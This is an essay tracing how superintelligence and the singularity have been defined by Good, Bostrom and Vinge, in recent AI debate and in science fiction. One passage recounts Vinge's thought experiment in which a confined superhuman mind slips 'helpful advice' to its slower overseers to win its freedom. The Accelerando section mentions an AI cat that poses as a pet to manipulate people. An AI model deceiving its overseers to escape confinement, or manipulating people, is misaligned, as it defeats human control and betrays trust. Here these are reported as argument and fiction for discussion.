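# Is superintelligence already here or always just ahead? How the threshold has been defined in science fiction, research and public debate

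## What do "superintelligence" and "the singularity" mean?

Superintelligence roughly means intelligence far above the human level, and the singularity is the turning point that many writers expect it to bring. In 2026 people disagree about whether superintelligence already exists. A few technology leaders apply the word to today's AI. Tom's Guide objects to this usage in *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’*, and some researchers hold that the same systems are not yet even generally intelligent.

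This disagreement is partly about what the machines can do, but much of it comes from the vocabulary, which different people coined or borrowed for different purposes over about sixty years.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked on Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking team, set out the classic version of the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it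 were docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The first step of this argument is fairly solid. People built the machine, so if it is a better designer than they are, it should be able to improve its own design. The later steps are less certain. Each new machine is a better designer than the last, but the easy improvements have already been made, and the next ones may be harder to find. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on whether the designers' skill grows faster than the difficulty of the remaining work.

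How machine capability grows depends on how the rate of improvement relates to the current level. Let I stand for that level, although nobody has an agreed unit for it. If the rate of improvement is proportional to I, so that dI/dt = kI, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. If each doubling also makes the next one faster, the equation might instead be dI/dt = kI², which gives hyperbolic growth. If the first doubling then takes a year, the second takes six months, the third takes three, and so on, and all the doublings together add up to two years. In this model, I passes every finite value before the two years are over, and mathematicians call the two-year point a singularity.

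No physical system does this. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), points out that some form of friction normally bends such a curve into an S-shape long before it gets near the singular point. The report also notes that people now use "the Singularity" for any very rapid take-off in AI, including exponential growth, which has no mathematical singularity.

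In the 1950s, the mathematician John von Neumann spoke of technology approaching an "essential singularity" in human history, beyond which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, did much to spread the term with his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He read von Neumann as describing ordinary progress speeding up, but he considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers reports a narrower usage, in which the word means Good's intelligence explosion. Today the term usually combines these ideas and means the event or period in which superhuman intelligence starts to drive progress and people can no longer predict what will happen.

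### Bostrom's definition and its three forms

"Superintelligence" caught on instead of Good's "ultraintelligent". The most quoted definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which describes it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of ...". Superintelligence in a machine is usually called ASI, for artificial superintelligence. Bostrom deliberately left open what the intellect is made of and whether it has conscious experience.

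Bostrom offered this wording as tentative, and a chapter later replaced it with one about intellects far superior to "the best current human minds" in "many very general cognitive domains". The second wording is harder to meet because it compares machines with the best minds instead of humans in general, but easier because it covers "many" domains instead of "virtually all". *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom 1998) is stricter than either, requiring superiority to the best human brains in "practically every field", expressly including general wisdom and social skills. These differences mattered little while the whole subject was hypothetical, but a machine that outdid the typical professional at nearly everything, and the leading specialists at rather little, might meet the first definition and would fail the other two.

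Bostrom also distinguished three ways in which an intellect can be superior. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can, but several orders of magnitude faster. A human brain copied into software and running at ten thousand times its natural pace could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance vastly exceeds that of any existing system. Bostrom's example is an imaginary planet with Earth's communications technology and a million times its population. If one person in ten billion is a genius on the level of Newton or Einstein, 700,000 such people would be alive there at once. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in kind, as people are compared with chimpanzees. It might solve problems that no number of ordinary people could solve together.

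Speed is the easiest of the three to recognise, because an observer only has to time how long a piece of work takes to finish. Quality is much harder to recognise, and Bostrom conceded that the notion is murky because nobody has dealt with a mind more intelligent than the most intelligent humans.

The collective form raises a different difficulty because humanity already works in groups. In 1998 Bostrom ruled out companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and do many things worse than a single brain does (one cannot hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community"). His 2014 book is more open to counting groups, but excludes present-day civilisation by fixing the threshold at early twenty-first-century performance. Compared with the people of the Pleistocene, when the world's population was at most a thousandth of today's, modern humanity would come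 close to qualifying. The "super" in superintelligence is therefore always relative to a changing human baseline, made up of the people, tools and time with which the machine is compared.

The differences between the forms may not matter in the long run, because any one of them could develop the technology to build the others. Bostrom therefore treated their "indirect reach" as equal. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, goes further, suggesting that a fast single mind could do whatever a comparable group does, without the group's communication overhead. AI also blurs the line between a single mind and a group, because one program can run as many copies at once. Genewein and colleagues count a collective of millions of such copies as a single system. To compensate, they require it to outperform large groups of human experts, whereas Bostrom required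 a superintelligence to outperform only the best individual minds.

### General intelligence, chess and jagged capability

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower threshold than superintelligence. It refers to an AI system roughly as capable as a person across most cognitive tasks. Genewein and colleagues use the median human as the point of comparison.

That phrase covers two measurements, which Musser separates in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a September 2026 article for *Scientific American*. One is how many kinds of task a system can attempt, and the other is how well it does them. A pocket calculator is far above human level but extremely narrow, while the first large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text by predicting the next word, were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed, cares chiefly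 about breadth and so holds that AGI arrived some years ago, when machines mastered language. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who promoted the term AGI before companies took it up, disagrees. He thinks that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the entire internet before it could reason, and that today's machines should not yet be called "general".

Agüera y Arcas also complains that many people who now say "AGI" mean superintelligence. Older writers distinguished clearly between the two. In the expert surveys reported in Bostrom's book, respondents put the chance of superintelligence within two years of human-level AI at 10 per cent, and within thirty years at 75 per cent. Bostrom expected superintelligence to follow sooner than the respondents did, but not immediately.

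Chess shows why the definition has to include breadth. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists* rightly describes chess as a domain where superhuman intelligence has been a reality for decades. But a chess program cannot draft a letter or diagnose an illness, and Bostrom denied that the program Deep Fritz was a superintelligence for this reason. Genewein and colleagues likewise exclude AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. If superhuman skill in one domain were enough, the pocket calculator would have qualified half a century ago. When a system's superiority is limited to a particular domain, Bostrom names the domain, as in "engineering superintelligence".

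Current language models are harder to place than Deep Fritz. They attempt almost anything a person can put into words, so they are not narrow, but their performance is very uneven. Having abilities far above human level on some tasks and below it on others is called jagged capability. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) lists results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, including 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. The two scores are only a loose illustration because the tests do not share a scale, but far more people can use a computer than can do research mathematics.

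When a system's abilities are jagged, its classification can depend on words like "most" and "virtually all". A system might beat every human expert at ninety of a hundred cognitive tasks and do worse than a schoolchild at the other ten. It would be better than the median person at "most" of the tasks, which seems to make it an AGI, but it would fall short on "virtually all", which seems to rule out superintelligence. Both classifications could change if someone else drew up the list or split one of the ten failures into twenty separate tasks.

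A jagged system may also never pass through a stage at which it is simply as good as a person. Genewein and colleagues consider current models "superhuman in many respects" but not yet general enough, so they infer that the first AGI will already be superhuman at many things. By the time its worst abilities reach the human level, its best will have been far above that level for years. Somebody who judges by the best abilities will therefore date the arrival of superintelligence earlier than somebody who follows Bostrom's wording, under which the date depends on the worst ones.

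### Ability, event and transformation

"It has arrived" can also mean three different things. It may mean that some system has a certain ability, the kind Bostrom's definition describes. It may mean that an event has begun, the self-accelerating progress that Good called an intelligence explosion. Or it may mean that society has gone through a transformation of the kind von Neumann had in mind. Good argued that the ability would lead to the event, and people often use "singularity" for all three without distinguishing them, but each can be true without the other two.

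Bostrom's definition of superintelligence concerns ability. A system that greatly outperforms people in virtually every field would meet it even if the laboratory that trained it left it on a disconnected computer with no research to do. In that case, progress would not accelerate and nobody's life would change.

An intelligence explosion does not need a superintelligence to start it. Bostrom described a "seed AI", a program able to improve its own design, and thought it could start an explosion while still below human level in most respects, if it had a particular talent for coding and AI research. In the early rounds, progress would be self-accelerating, but there would be no superintelligence yet and the world outside the laboratory would look the same as before. Something short of this is already happening. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said that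 the field had not reached self-improving AI but was at the stage of "AI that improves bits of the next AI ..." (quoted in Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?*). His description fits an early stage of Good's process, but it fits equally well a process that speeds up research for a while and then levels off.

Genewein and colleagues describe a scenario, "Cognitive Industrialization", in which AI transforms society without superintelligence or a singularity. They estimate, conservatively in their view, that better hardware and more efficient algorithms cut the computing cost of a fixed AI workload to a quarter each year. Over ten years the cost would fall by a factor of 4¹⁰, or about a million, so a job that costs a billion dollars today would cost a little under a thousand. Work that only the largest companies can now buy would become an ordinary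 commodity, with effects on employment, education and politics that they compare to those of mechanical industrialisation. The scenario assumes no further breakthrough in what the best systems can do, and costs fall exponentially at a steady rate, without runaway acceleration. It does assume that the trend lasts and that useful work will not require ever larger and more expensive models, though they acknowledge that it might.

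The three claims call for different evidence. A claim of ability needs a comparison between the machine and a stated human baseline. A claim of transformation needs facts about work, wages and institutions, which may lag the technology by years. The claim of an event is probably the hardest to establish, because it concerns rates of change. AI speeds research up while the growing difficulty of the research slows it down, and the long-run outcome depends on the difference between the two rates. According to Genewein and colleagues, that difference is hard to measure reliably in the early phase, so an intelligence explosion could be some way along before anyone could distinguish it from a few years of good progress.

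## What did Vernor Vinge predict, and by when?

Vernor Vinge predicted that people would create greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. He gave that range in 1993 and still stood by it in 2010. His prediction of what would arrive is less clear than his dates, because he described it differently from one text to the next.

### From the Omni column to the 1993 essay

Vinge taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University. In a 2001 interview reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he recalled first using the term "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. In January 1983 he published an opinion column of about 900 words in Omni magazine. He lists it in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". He wrote that people would soon create intelligences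 greater than their own, and that nobody would be able to understand the world after that. He compared this turning point to the inside of a black hole. He thought the prospect already troubled science fiction writers. To set a story more than a century ahead, he wrote, they needed a nuclear war in between to hold back progress enough for the world to stay intelligible.

Ten years later Vinge presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored. This time he listed ways the singularity might happen, gave a range of years and described some signs to watch for.

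He saw four routes to superhuman intelligence:

- Computers become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, wake up as a superhuman entity.
- The connection between person and computer becomes so intimate that one could reasonably call the user superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect itself.

Only the first route is artificial intelligence in the usual sense. Vinge called work on networks and interfaces "intelligence amplification", and thought it was very likely a much easier route than pure AI, because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans. He suggested letting teams of humans and computers into chess tournaments, to see what a person could add to a program that already beat almost everyone. He expected the fastest progress from the Internet, and thought it might bring on the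 singularity first.

Vinge started from I. J. Good's point that a machine better at design can design its own successor, and he gave a reason to expect the process to be fast. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection, which has to try each solution in the world. Humans can run "what if's" in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that machines running such simulations faster still would open a gap between themselves and humans as wide as the one between humans and other animals. Developments once thought to be a million years away would probably come within a century, and he spoke of the new era beginning within a month or two of the first breakthrough, or even a day or two.

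The argument is strongest for research limited mainly by thinking. A mathematician who thinks faster works faster almost in proportion, but a chemist still has to wait for the reaction unless a simulation is good enough to replace it. Vinge did not estimate what share of research is of each kind.

### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge drew his best-known distinction while discussing whether people could confine a superhuman machine. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining such machines and examining their results before using them. Vinge asked readers to imagine themselves confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, so that the masters do about half a minute's worth of thinking for each year of the prisoner's. He argued that over some years the prisoner could surely devise "helpful advice" that happened to set them free.

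Vinge called a mind that is human-like but faster "weakly superhuman." He guessed that it would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, or tens of thousands of years of experience if it ran a million times faster than a human mind.

Vinge argued that strong superhumanity would be more than a faster mind. He asked whether a dog's mind, sped up enormously, would gain any human insight after a thousand years of "doggy living". He admitted that he could not say precisely what strong superhumanity would be like, but suggested that such minds would exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows, and could copy and merge pieces of themselves and expand or shrink their self-awareness to fit the problem. Weak and strong superhumanity correspond roughly to Bostrom's later speed and quality superintelligence.

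The difference matters to the claim that the future becomes unknowable. Given enough time, a person could follow a weakly superhuman mind's reasoning, because it consists of thoughts a person could have had. Only the strong kind gives much reason to think that people could never catch up. Vinge complained that most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak kind, and he wanted people to assume the strong kind when they thought about what would happen after superintelligence arrived.

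### Why 2005 to 2030?

Vinge wrote that greater-than-human intelligence would come "during the next thirty years". The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for the previous thirty years. If people keep repeating such a forecast, it can never fail, because the deadline moves each time. To avoid "a relative-time ambiguity", Vinge added that he would be surprised if the event occurred before 2005 or after 2030.

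The essay contains two deadlines. The thirty years ended in 2023, but the outer limit of 2030 has not yet passed. The word "surprised" also leaves the probability unclear. A forecaster who gives the event a 5 per cent chance of coming after 2030 would be surprised if it did, and one who gives it 20 per cent might be too.

Vinge based the dates largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants had agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec that computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. Vinge's window fits just inside that range. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believed, in which case computers might fall short by a factor of ten billion.

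If computing power doubles every eighteen months, a thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, or fifteen years, and a ten-billionfold increase about 33 doublings, or fifty years. The disagreement about neurons alone moves the date of equal hardware from 2007 to 2042. Vinge also expected the software to be tricky, with many false starts, so that self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware was substantially more powerful than the brain. His predicted window depended on Moravec's estimate being roughly right and the software not lagging too far behind the hardware.

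### Superhumanity, unpredictability or speed?

The 1993 essay is inconsistent about the essence of the singularity, which Vinge identifies as superhumanity in one place and the "intellectual runaway" in another. He added a third account in a 1995 interview with Wired, preserved in Elon University's records of early Internet predictions, saying he used the word because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point".

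In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's singularity concept, and 13 did (Hanson 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). Vinge replied to them, and a two-week public discussion followed on an email list.

Bostrom, one of the thirteen, distinguished the claims that superintelligence will exist, that progress will become almost vertical and that nobody can predict what comes next. If the first two turn out to be true and the third false, people could say either that a singularity happened and Vinge was partly mistaken about it, or that no singularity happened. Bostrom considered this a purely verbal question, but one that people had to settle before they could disagree about anything else.

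Several critics disputed Vinge's claim that superhuman minds would be unpredictable. Vinge had compared humans trying to understand their successors with goldfish trying to understand humans. Hanson replied that goldfish fail because they cannot think abstractly, and that a creature capable of abstract thought could grasp at least the general nature of a higher mind. In the email discussion, Finney (1998) argued that even insects can predict human behaviour fairly well. A butterfly knows nothing of human motives, but by expecting danger from all large animals it anticipates what humans do well enough for its own purposes. Humans might likewise foresee some of what a superhuman mind would do without understanding its thoughts.

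Others doubted the speed. Hanson pointed out that economic progress had accelerated enormously over the past hundred thousand years while the brain's processing speed stayed the same, and that computers had then become vastly faster without much effect on the rate of progress. Finney replied that computers might still have been too small a part of the world's thinking power to matter, but that they would dominate it within a few decades. Hanson answered that even then, computing power growing at its current rate would give a doubling time of perhaps two years. That would be extraordinary for an economy, but hardly a transformation in a month or two. The philosopher Max More expected human-level machines to become weakly superhuman easily, by running faster, but saw no reason why they should quickly become strongly superhuman. He observed that human-level intelligence already existed in humans,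 and cognitive scientists had not managed to raise it.

In his reply, Vinge reduced his position to two points. He thought superhuman intelligence could plausibly be created if technical progress continued for another few years, and that it would lead to forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He had borrowed "singularity" to describe a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description is needed, and had never meant that anything would become infinite. He considered very fast growth only a plausible side effect.

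Vinge conceded more on whether superhuman minds would be unknowable. His intuition still favoured the strong claim that they would be, but he increasingly found a milder picture plausible, in which the conscious part of a superhuman creature was not much deeper than a person, but vast unconscious processing gave it extraordinarily good "intuition". He agreed that people should speculate about such minds, and thought that doing so would be a matter of life and death if the transition turned out to be slow.

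Hanson gave up at this point and concluded that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans", and that his dramatic views on timing and speed were not part of the concept. This is a fair reading of the reply, and it makes the forecast easier to judge in one respect, because slow economic growth in 2030 would not by itself refute it. But whether the forecast comes true now depends on the meaning of "superhuman", which Vinge does not define in his two points.

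### The signs to watch for

Vinge named symptoms that would show whether the singularity was approaching, some in the 1993 essay and others in the 1998 reply. Most of the signs that it was not approaching come from two later talks, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* and *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007).

Signs that it is coming:

- Automation replaces higher and higher levels of work, and the truly productive jobs belong to a steadily smaller elite (1993).
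- Technological unemployment becomes lasting, so that jobs disappear altogether instead of moving to new sectors (1993 and 1998).
- Ideas spread ever faster, and even the most radical soon become commonplace (1993).
- Other creative workers run into the science fiction writers' difficulty. Vinge had heard comic-book writers worry about how to create spectacular effects once ordinary technology could produce anything visible (1993).
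- Builders of very large systems turn from deterministic software engineering to methods closer to biology, and people describe the most powerful systems in animal terms (1998).
- The most effective research organisations have no crippling shortage of scientists and engineers (1998).

Signs that it is not coming:

- Hardware performance levels off because nobody can automate the design work that further improvement needs. In 1993 Vinge expected to see this in the early 2000s if it was going to happen.
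- Software remains a matter of conventional engineering (1998 and 2007).
- Large software projects fail more and more spectacularly, until walking away is the only option (2005 and 2007).
- Demand for better hardware weakens because nobody can exploit it, so manufacturers slow down even though no physical barrier is in sight (2005 and 2007).
- Audio-visual entertainment becomes superb and databases enormous, but nothing ever "wakes up" (1993 and 2007).

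Vinge called the second future the "Age of Failed Dreams", and imagined elderly nerds in 2040 wandering around their retirement homes asking where the singularity was. In a September 1998 post, he ranked "no Singularity", caused by a failure to manage complex software, as the second most likely outcome, behind a very abrupt singularity arising from networks of small distributed devices.

Vinge expressed the software problem as a mock law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals. According to the Counterpoint, the greatest possible effectiveness of software, E, grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's power, H, so that E = c log H. Each doubling of H therefore adds the same amount, c log 2, to E. If H doubles every two years, the hardware becomes about a thousand times more powerful in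 twenty years, but the software improves by only ten equal steps. Exponential growth in hardware would then produce only linear growth in what computers can do. Vinge did not claim that the law was true, and he admitted that he had no measure for the "effectiveness" of software.

Some of these signs are more useful than others. Vinge conceded that some system disasters would happen even on the way to a singularity, so he preferred to watch programming methods. In 1993 he estimated that a new idea took about eighteen months to enter the culture, down from decades when he began writing, but added that he might just be losing his imagination with age. He left this estimate out of *Technological Singularity* (1993), the slightly changed version he published in the Whole Earth Review.

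A greater difficulty is that the signs may not appear in time. In the 2005 talk, Vinge distinguished a soft takeoff, which takes years, from a hard takeoff, which might take less than 100 hours and have no "obvious precursors". A world heading for a hard takeoff could therefore show few of the signs on his list. A soft takeoff would leave plenty of time to observe them, but he thought even its exact beginning and end might be "a matter of debate".

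### How the threshold changed

In 1993 Vinge remarked that a person with a PhD and a good workstation, even without a network connection, could "probably max any written intelligence test in existence". He evidently did not consider such a human-computer team superhuman. If the threshold were outscoring any unaided person on such a test, the team would have crossed it twelve years before the window opened. Vinge wrote that every improvement in people's access to information is "in some sense" an increase over natural intelligence, but he did not say at what point these gradual increases would amount to superhumanity.

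The network route has the same problem. In 2005 Vinge called humanity as a whole "already a greater-than-human source of wisdom". In the September 1998 post, he also recalled that when he discussed these ideas at an AI conference in 1982, an audience member said one version of the singularity had happened centuries earlier. Damien Sullivan, another participant in the 1998 debate, made a similar case for companies. He argued that no single person fully understands a Boeing 747, so the organisation that builds one already does something beyond an individual mind.

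Vinge set a much stricter standard in his 2007 talk. He defined the singularity as the creation of beings "who surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension", and added that humans might also become such beings. This is a dominance definition, which requires superiority at every task, or virtually every task. The PhD with the workstation would not meet it, and neither would a machine that was brilliant at mathematics but mediocre at fiction.

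A year later Vinge returned to looser wording. In *Signs of the Singularity*, an essay for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, he expected creatures of "more than human intelligence" and repeated that he would be surprised if they had not appeared by 2030, provided that the world avoided catastrophe. He expected some combination of five scenarios, which Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* quotes in full:

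| Scenario | What becomes superhuman |
|---|---|
| AI | A computer |
| Intelligence amplification | A person working through a computer interface |
| Biomedical | A person with an improved brain |
| Internet | Humanity together with its networks, computers and databases |
| Digital Gaia | The network of microprocessors embedded in everyday objects |

The first four correspond to the routes he described in 1993, and Digital Gaia is new. In the same issue, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the singularity would be a period, not an event, and suggested that it might happen without people noticing. Vinge took up this suggestion. He thought the Internet scenario was the most likely to leave people arguing about whether the singularity had occurred, because there might be no explicit evidence of a superhuman player. Digital Gaia would be harder to deny because the everyday world would become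 palpably strange. He still thought a hard takeoff was possible, perhaps after a research group's experiment finally succeeded, and Gizmodo quotes his estimate that the result would transform the world "in just a matter of hours".

Vinge did not change the date. In April 2009, Boing Boing's *Vernor Vinge predicts singularity by 2030* (2009) reported another interview in which he stood by it. In July 2010, Vinge (2010) told a conference on applied AI that the singularity was still the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for the relatively near future, on the schedule he had given in 1993. But he opened that talk with the strict wording of 2007, so the years 2005 to 2030 now applied to superiority in every intellectual and creative dimension. He had originally applied them to "greater than human intelligence". He may have considered these the same thing, but a machine with very uneven abilities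 could meet the original description by 2030 without meeting the stricter one.

Vinge's evidence in 2010 was partly that hardware remained on Moravec's curve, but he put more weight on the number of different projects that might succeed. He said that watching them from year to year felt less like seeing a trend than an avalanche. Having several routes does improve the odds if they can fail independently. If five such routes each had a 30 per cent chance of success, the chance that all of them would fail would be 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. But Vinge's routes are not independent, because most of them need software that can exploit ever more powerful hardware, and Murphy's Counterpoint would hold them back together. The biomedical route depends least on computers, but by 2010 he no longer listed it separately.

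## How do science fiction writers show the moment of arrival?

Most science fiction writers show the arrival of superintelligence indirectly, through its effects on characters who cannot follow it. Writers can invent a faster ship or a larger empire by extending what readers already know, but to put a superhuman mind's reasoning on the page, they would have to do that reasoning themselves. Vernor Vinge ran into this difficulty early in his career. According to the Lifeboat Foundation, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, he proposed a story about a human with amplified intelligence to the editor John W. Campbell, who replied: "Sorry — you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

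Vinge came to think that the whole genre had this problem. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* he wrote that writers of hard science fiction, the kind that tries to respect known science, increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place the unknowable millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations put it in the near future. In 2003 he told the interviewer Jayme Lynn Blaschke that he liked stories on the scale of interstellar empires, but that such empires now seemed post-human, and neither he nor his readers were. He added that one can often see where an author has put something into a story just to keep the background intelligible.

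### Ways round the difficulty

The easiest way is to leave the event out of the story. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry gives several examples. Frank Herbert set *Dune* (1965) in a society that had banned AI long before, and Charles Stross began *Singularity Sky* (2003) well after the event. Vinge came closer to the event in *Marooned in Realtime* (1986). His characters sit out the crucial period in stasis fields, sealed bubbles in which no time passes, and emerge to find an Earth without people. They argue about whether humanity rose to a higher form of existence or somebody exterminated it. Vinge implies that a singularity took place, but the survivors' only evidence is the empty Earth, which fits either theory.

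In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), Vinge made the threshold a place. As readers on the forum LessWrong explain, the novel's galaxy consists of concentric Zones, and the farther out a traveller goes, the more advanced the technology that nature allows, up to faster-than-light travel and superintelligence. The superintelligences, called Powers, mostly leave lesser beings alone, because the inner Zones would kill a Power, and they tend to burn out or disappear within a couple of decades. A human expedition exploring an ancient archive revives the Blight, a Power that enjoys harming others. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Vinge, Vernor* entry, the Blight is still destroying every sentient culture in its path two books later.

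The Zones let Vinge keep characters of human ability apart from godlike ones. He told Blaschke that they gave him "a very tunable restriction on progress". They also let him explore a future in which no singularity happens. Vinge explained in 1998 that in the region he called the Slow Zone, technical progress levels off after a few hundred years, and people look back on the present as an age of failed dreams.

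The LessWrong readers disagreed about what makes a mind superhuman, which a line on a map does not explain. One thought the deciding factor was an algorithm, since the Blight becomes unstoppable once somebody runs it. Another replied that the algorithm could run only because the archive lay in a region where physics permits enormous computation. Vinge's forecast for the real world also depended on algorithms and computing power, and he never settled how much each one mattered.

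Other writers approach superior minds through characters closer to the reader's own level. "Bookworm, Run!" (1966), the first story Vinge sold in the United States, is about a chimpanzee that researchers have made more intelligent, with its brain linked to a computer. Its intelligence rises towards the reader's own, so the reader can follow most of the change and then imagine a similar step up from a human. Campbell's refusal applied to that second step. In *Brain Wave* (1954), Poul Anderson made everyone on Earth more intelligent and told part of the story through people with intellectual disabilities, who end up closest to the reader's level. The witnesses in Greg Bear's *Blood Music* (1985) are people immune to a biological transformation that overtakes everyone else.

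This approach conveys the size of a gap very well, but only by analogy. A story about a chimpanzee assumes that a mind above the human level would be as opaque to people as people are to chimpanzees, which Robin Hanson disputed in his 1998 exchange with Vinge.

The Polish writer Stanisław Lem took the opposite approach in *Golem XIV* (1981) and let the superior mind explain itself. Golem, a computer built for the American military, loses interest in strategy and instead lectures to scientists, who understand part of what it tells them. Eventually it falls silent. Lem had to write the lectures himself, so everything intelligible in them is something a very clever human could think. In Vinge's terms, he could show weak superhumanity directly but could only suggest strong superhumanity through hints, gaps and the final silence.

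A writer can also leave the characters unsure whether a superior mind is present. In Vinge's *Rainbows End* (2006), intelligence officials hire an online agent who appears as a rabbit, and they come to suspect that it may be an AI, but Vinge never confirms it. He had raised a more extreme possibility in his 1998 replies to critics, that people might take a superhuman creation for "just another force of nature", and gave the Zones as an example. On that reading, the Zones that divide his fictional galaxy might be the work of a mind that nobody recognises.

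### The quarrel in *Accelerando*

The fullest argument in fiction about when the singularity happened takes place in a bar. Charles Stross published *Accelerando* as nine linked stories between 2001 and 2004 and as a novel in 2005. By the fifth chapter, set around the 2040s, sixty-three people are living as software aboard a starship the size of a drinks can, nearly three light years from home. Donna, a journalist, joins Pierre, Boris and Su Ang in a simulated Amsterdam café. She asks whether they believe in the singularity and, if so, where it is. In the scene that Stross (2005), in *Accelerando*, wrote for them, three people give her six answers:

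| Speaker | Answer | What the speaker takes the singularity to be |
|---|---|---|
| Pierre | It resembles the Christian rapture: "The rapture of the nerds" | People leaving their bodies behind and going to heaven |
| Pierre | Four years ago, when the ship's software started running | Apparently, people living as software on a starship |
| Su Ang | "Back in the teens", when Amber's father freed the uploaded lobsters | Apparently, the first uploaded minds gaining their freedom |
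| Boris | It has not happened yet | An infinite rate of change, after which earlier beings cannot predict the future |
| Pierre | 6 June 1969, at eleven in the morning | The start of a world that nobody could have predicted from earlier events |
| Boris | Never: it is a "load of religious junk" | A Christian belief recycled for atheists |

The lobsters come from the first chapter. They were the first creatures whose nervous systems anybody copied into software, and Amber's father, Manfred Macx, negotiated their release. The 1969 date marks what Pierre calls the first Internet connection, when one of the network's routing computers sent packets to another. (In reality the first message crossed the ARPANET, the Internet's forerunner, on 29 October that year.)

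Boris starts with the mathematical definition of a singularity, an infinite rate of change. No physical process reaches one, so his "not yet" means "never", and his move to calling the whole idea religious is less of a reversal than it looks. Pierre keeps only the unpredictability, which lets him give a date but makes the definition too broad. Reviewing the novel in 2005, the blogger lethargic_man pointed out that one could make a good case for the invention of writing, around 3100 BCE, or for agriculture, some ten thousand years ago. A reader replied that unpredictability was necessary but not sufficient, and that a true singularity also needs a sustained, increasing rate of change that unaugmented humans cannot keep up with. Another reader then asked whether a stick and a clay tablet count as augmentation. If they do, the human baseline has been shifting since the Bronze Age, and it is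 unclear which humans must be unable to keep up.

When Boris dismisses the singularity, Su Ang, who cares about how people live, reminds him that sixty-odd human minds have moved, while still awake, from their heads into a computer the size of a fingertip, and are about to connect it to a network that ancient aliens built. She asks how he can call the idea of a fundamental change in the human condition nonsense. Boris answers that "the singularity is nonsense, not uploading". He accepts every fact she lists and objects only to the word "singularity", so more evidence could not settle their disagreement.

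None of the three mentions superhuman intelligence, though Vinge had called it the essence of the singularity. Uploading a person does not in itself make them superhuman. But Aineko, a cat in the bar when Donna arrives, is a strong candidate for a superhuman mind. It began as a robotic toy and has since decoded an alien message that a whole team of specialists could not. Amber, whose father used to own Aineko, took years to believe that it was conscious, and the narrator remarks that a "flat-earth wing" of AI researchers still denies that anyone has engineered a conscious machine. In comments on LessWrong, Stross added that Aineko narrates the book, looks like a pet because that makes people easier to manipulate, and runs the human "survivors" of the last chapter as simulations for its own reasons.

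The narrator gives its own dates for the change. Shortly before the bar scene, it sends greetings from "the last megasecond before the discontinuity", which puts the break less than twelve days away, and it later welcomes the reader to "the moment of maximum change". This fits Boris's first answer best, but Stross gave the title "Singularity" to the third part of the novel, which starts two chapters later. Like the survivors in *Marooned in Realtime*, the roughly two billion mostly unmodified humans left on Earth after the change cannot tell progress from catastrophe. They wonder why the civilisation around them has gone quiet, "mistaking acceleration for collapse".

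A character in Ken MacLeod's *The Cassini Division* (1998) had already spoken of "the Rapture for nerds". Stross's own opinion is close to Boris's last answer. In *Dude, you broke the future!*, the text of a December 2017 talk, Stross (2018) called transhumanism, the movement to transcend human limits through technology, "a warmed-over Christian heresy". He argued that the story of the singularity requires a miracle at many points.

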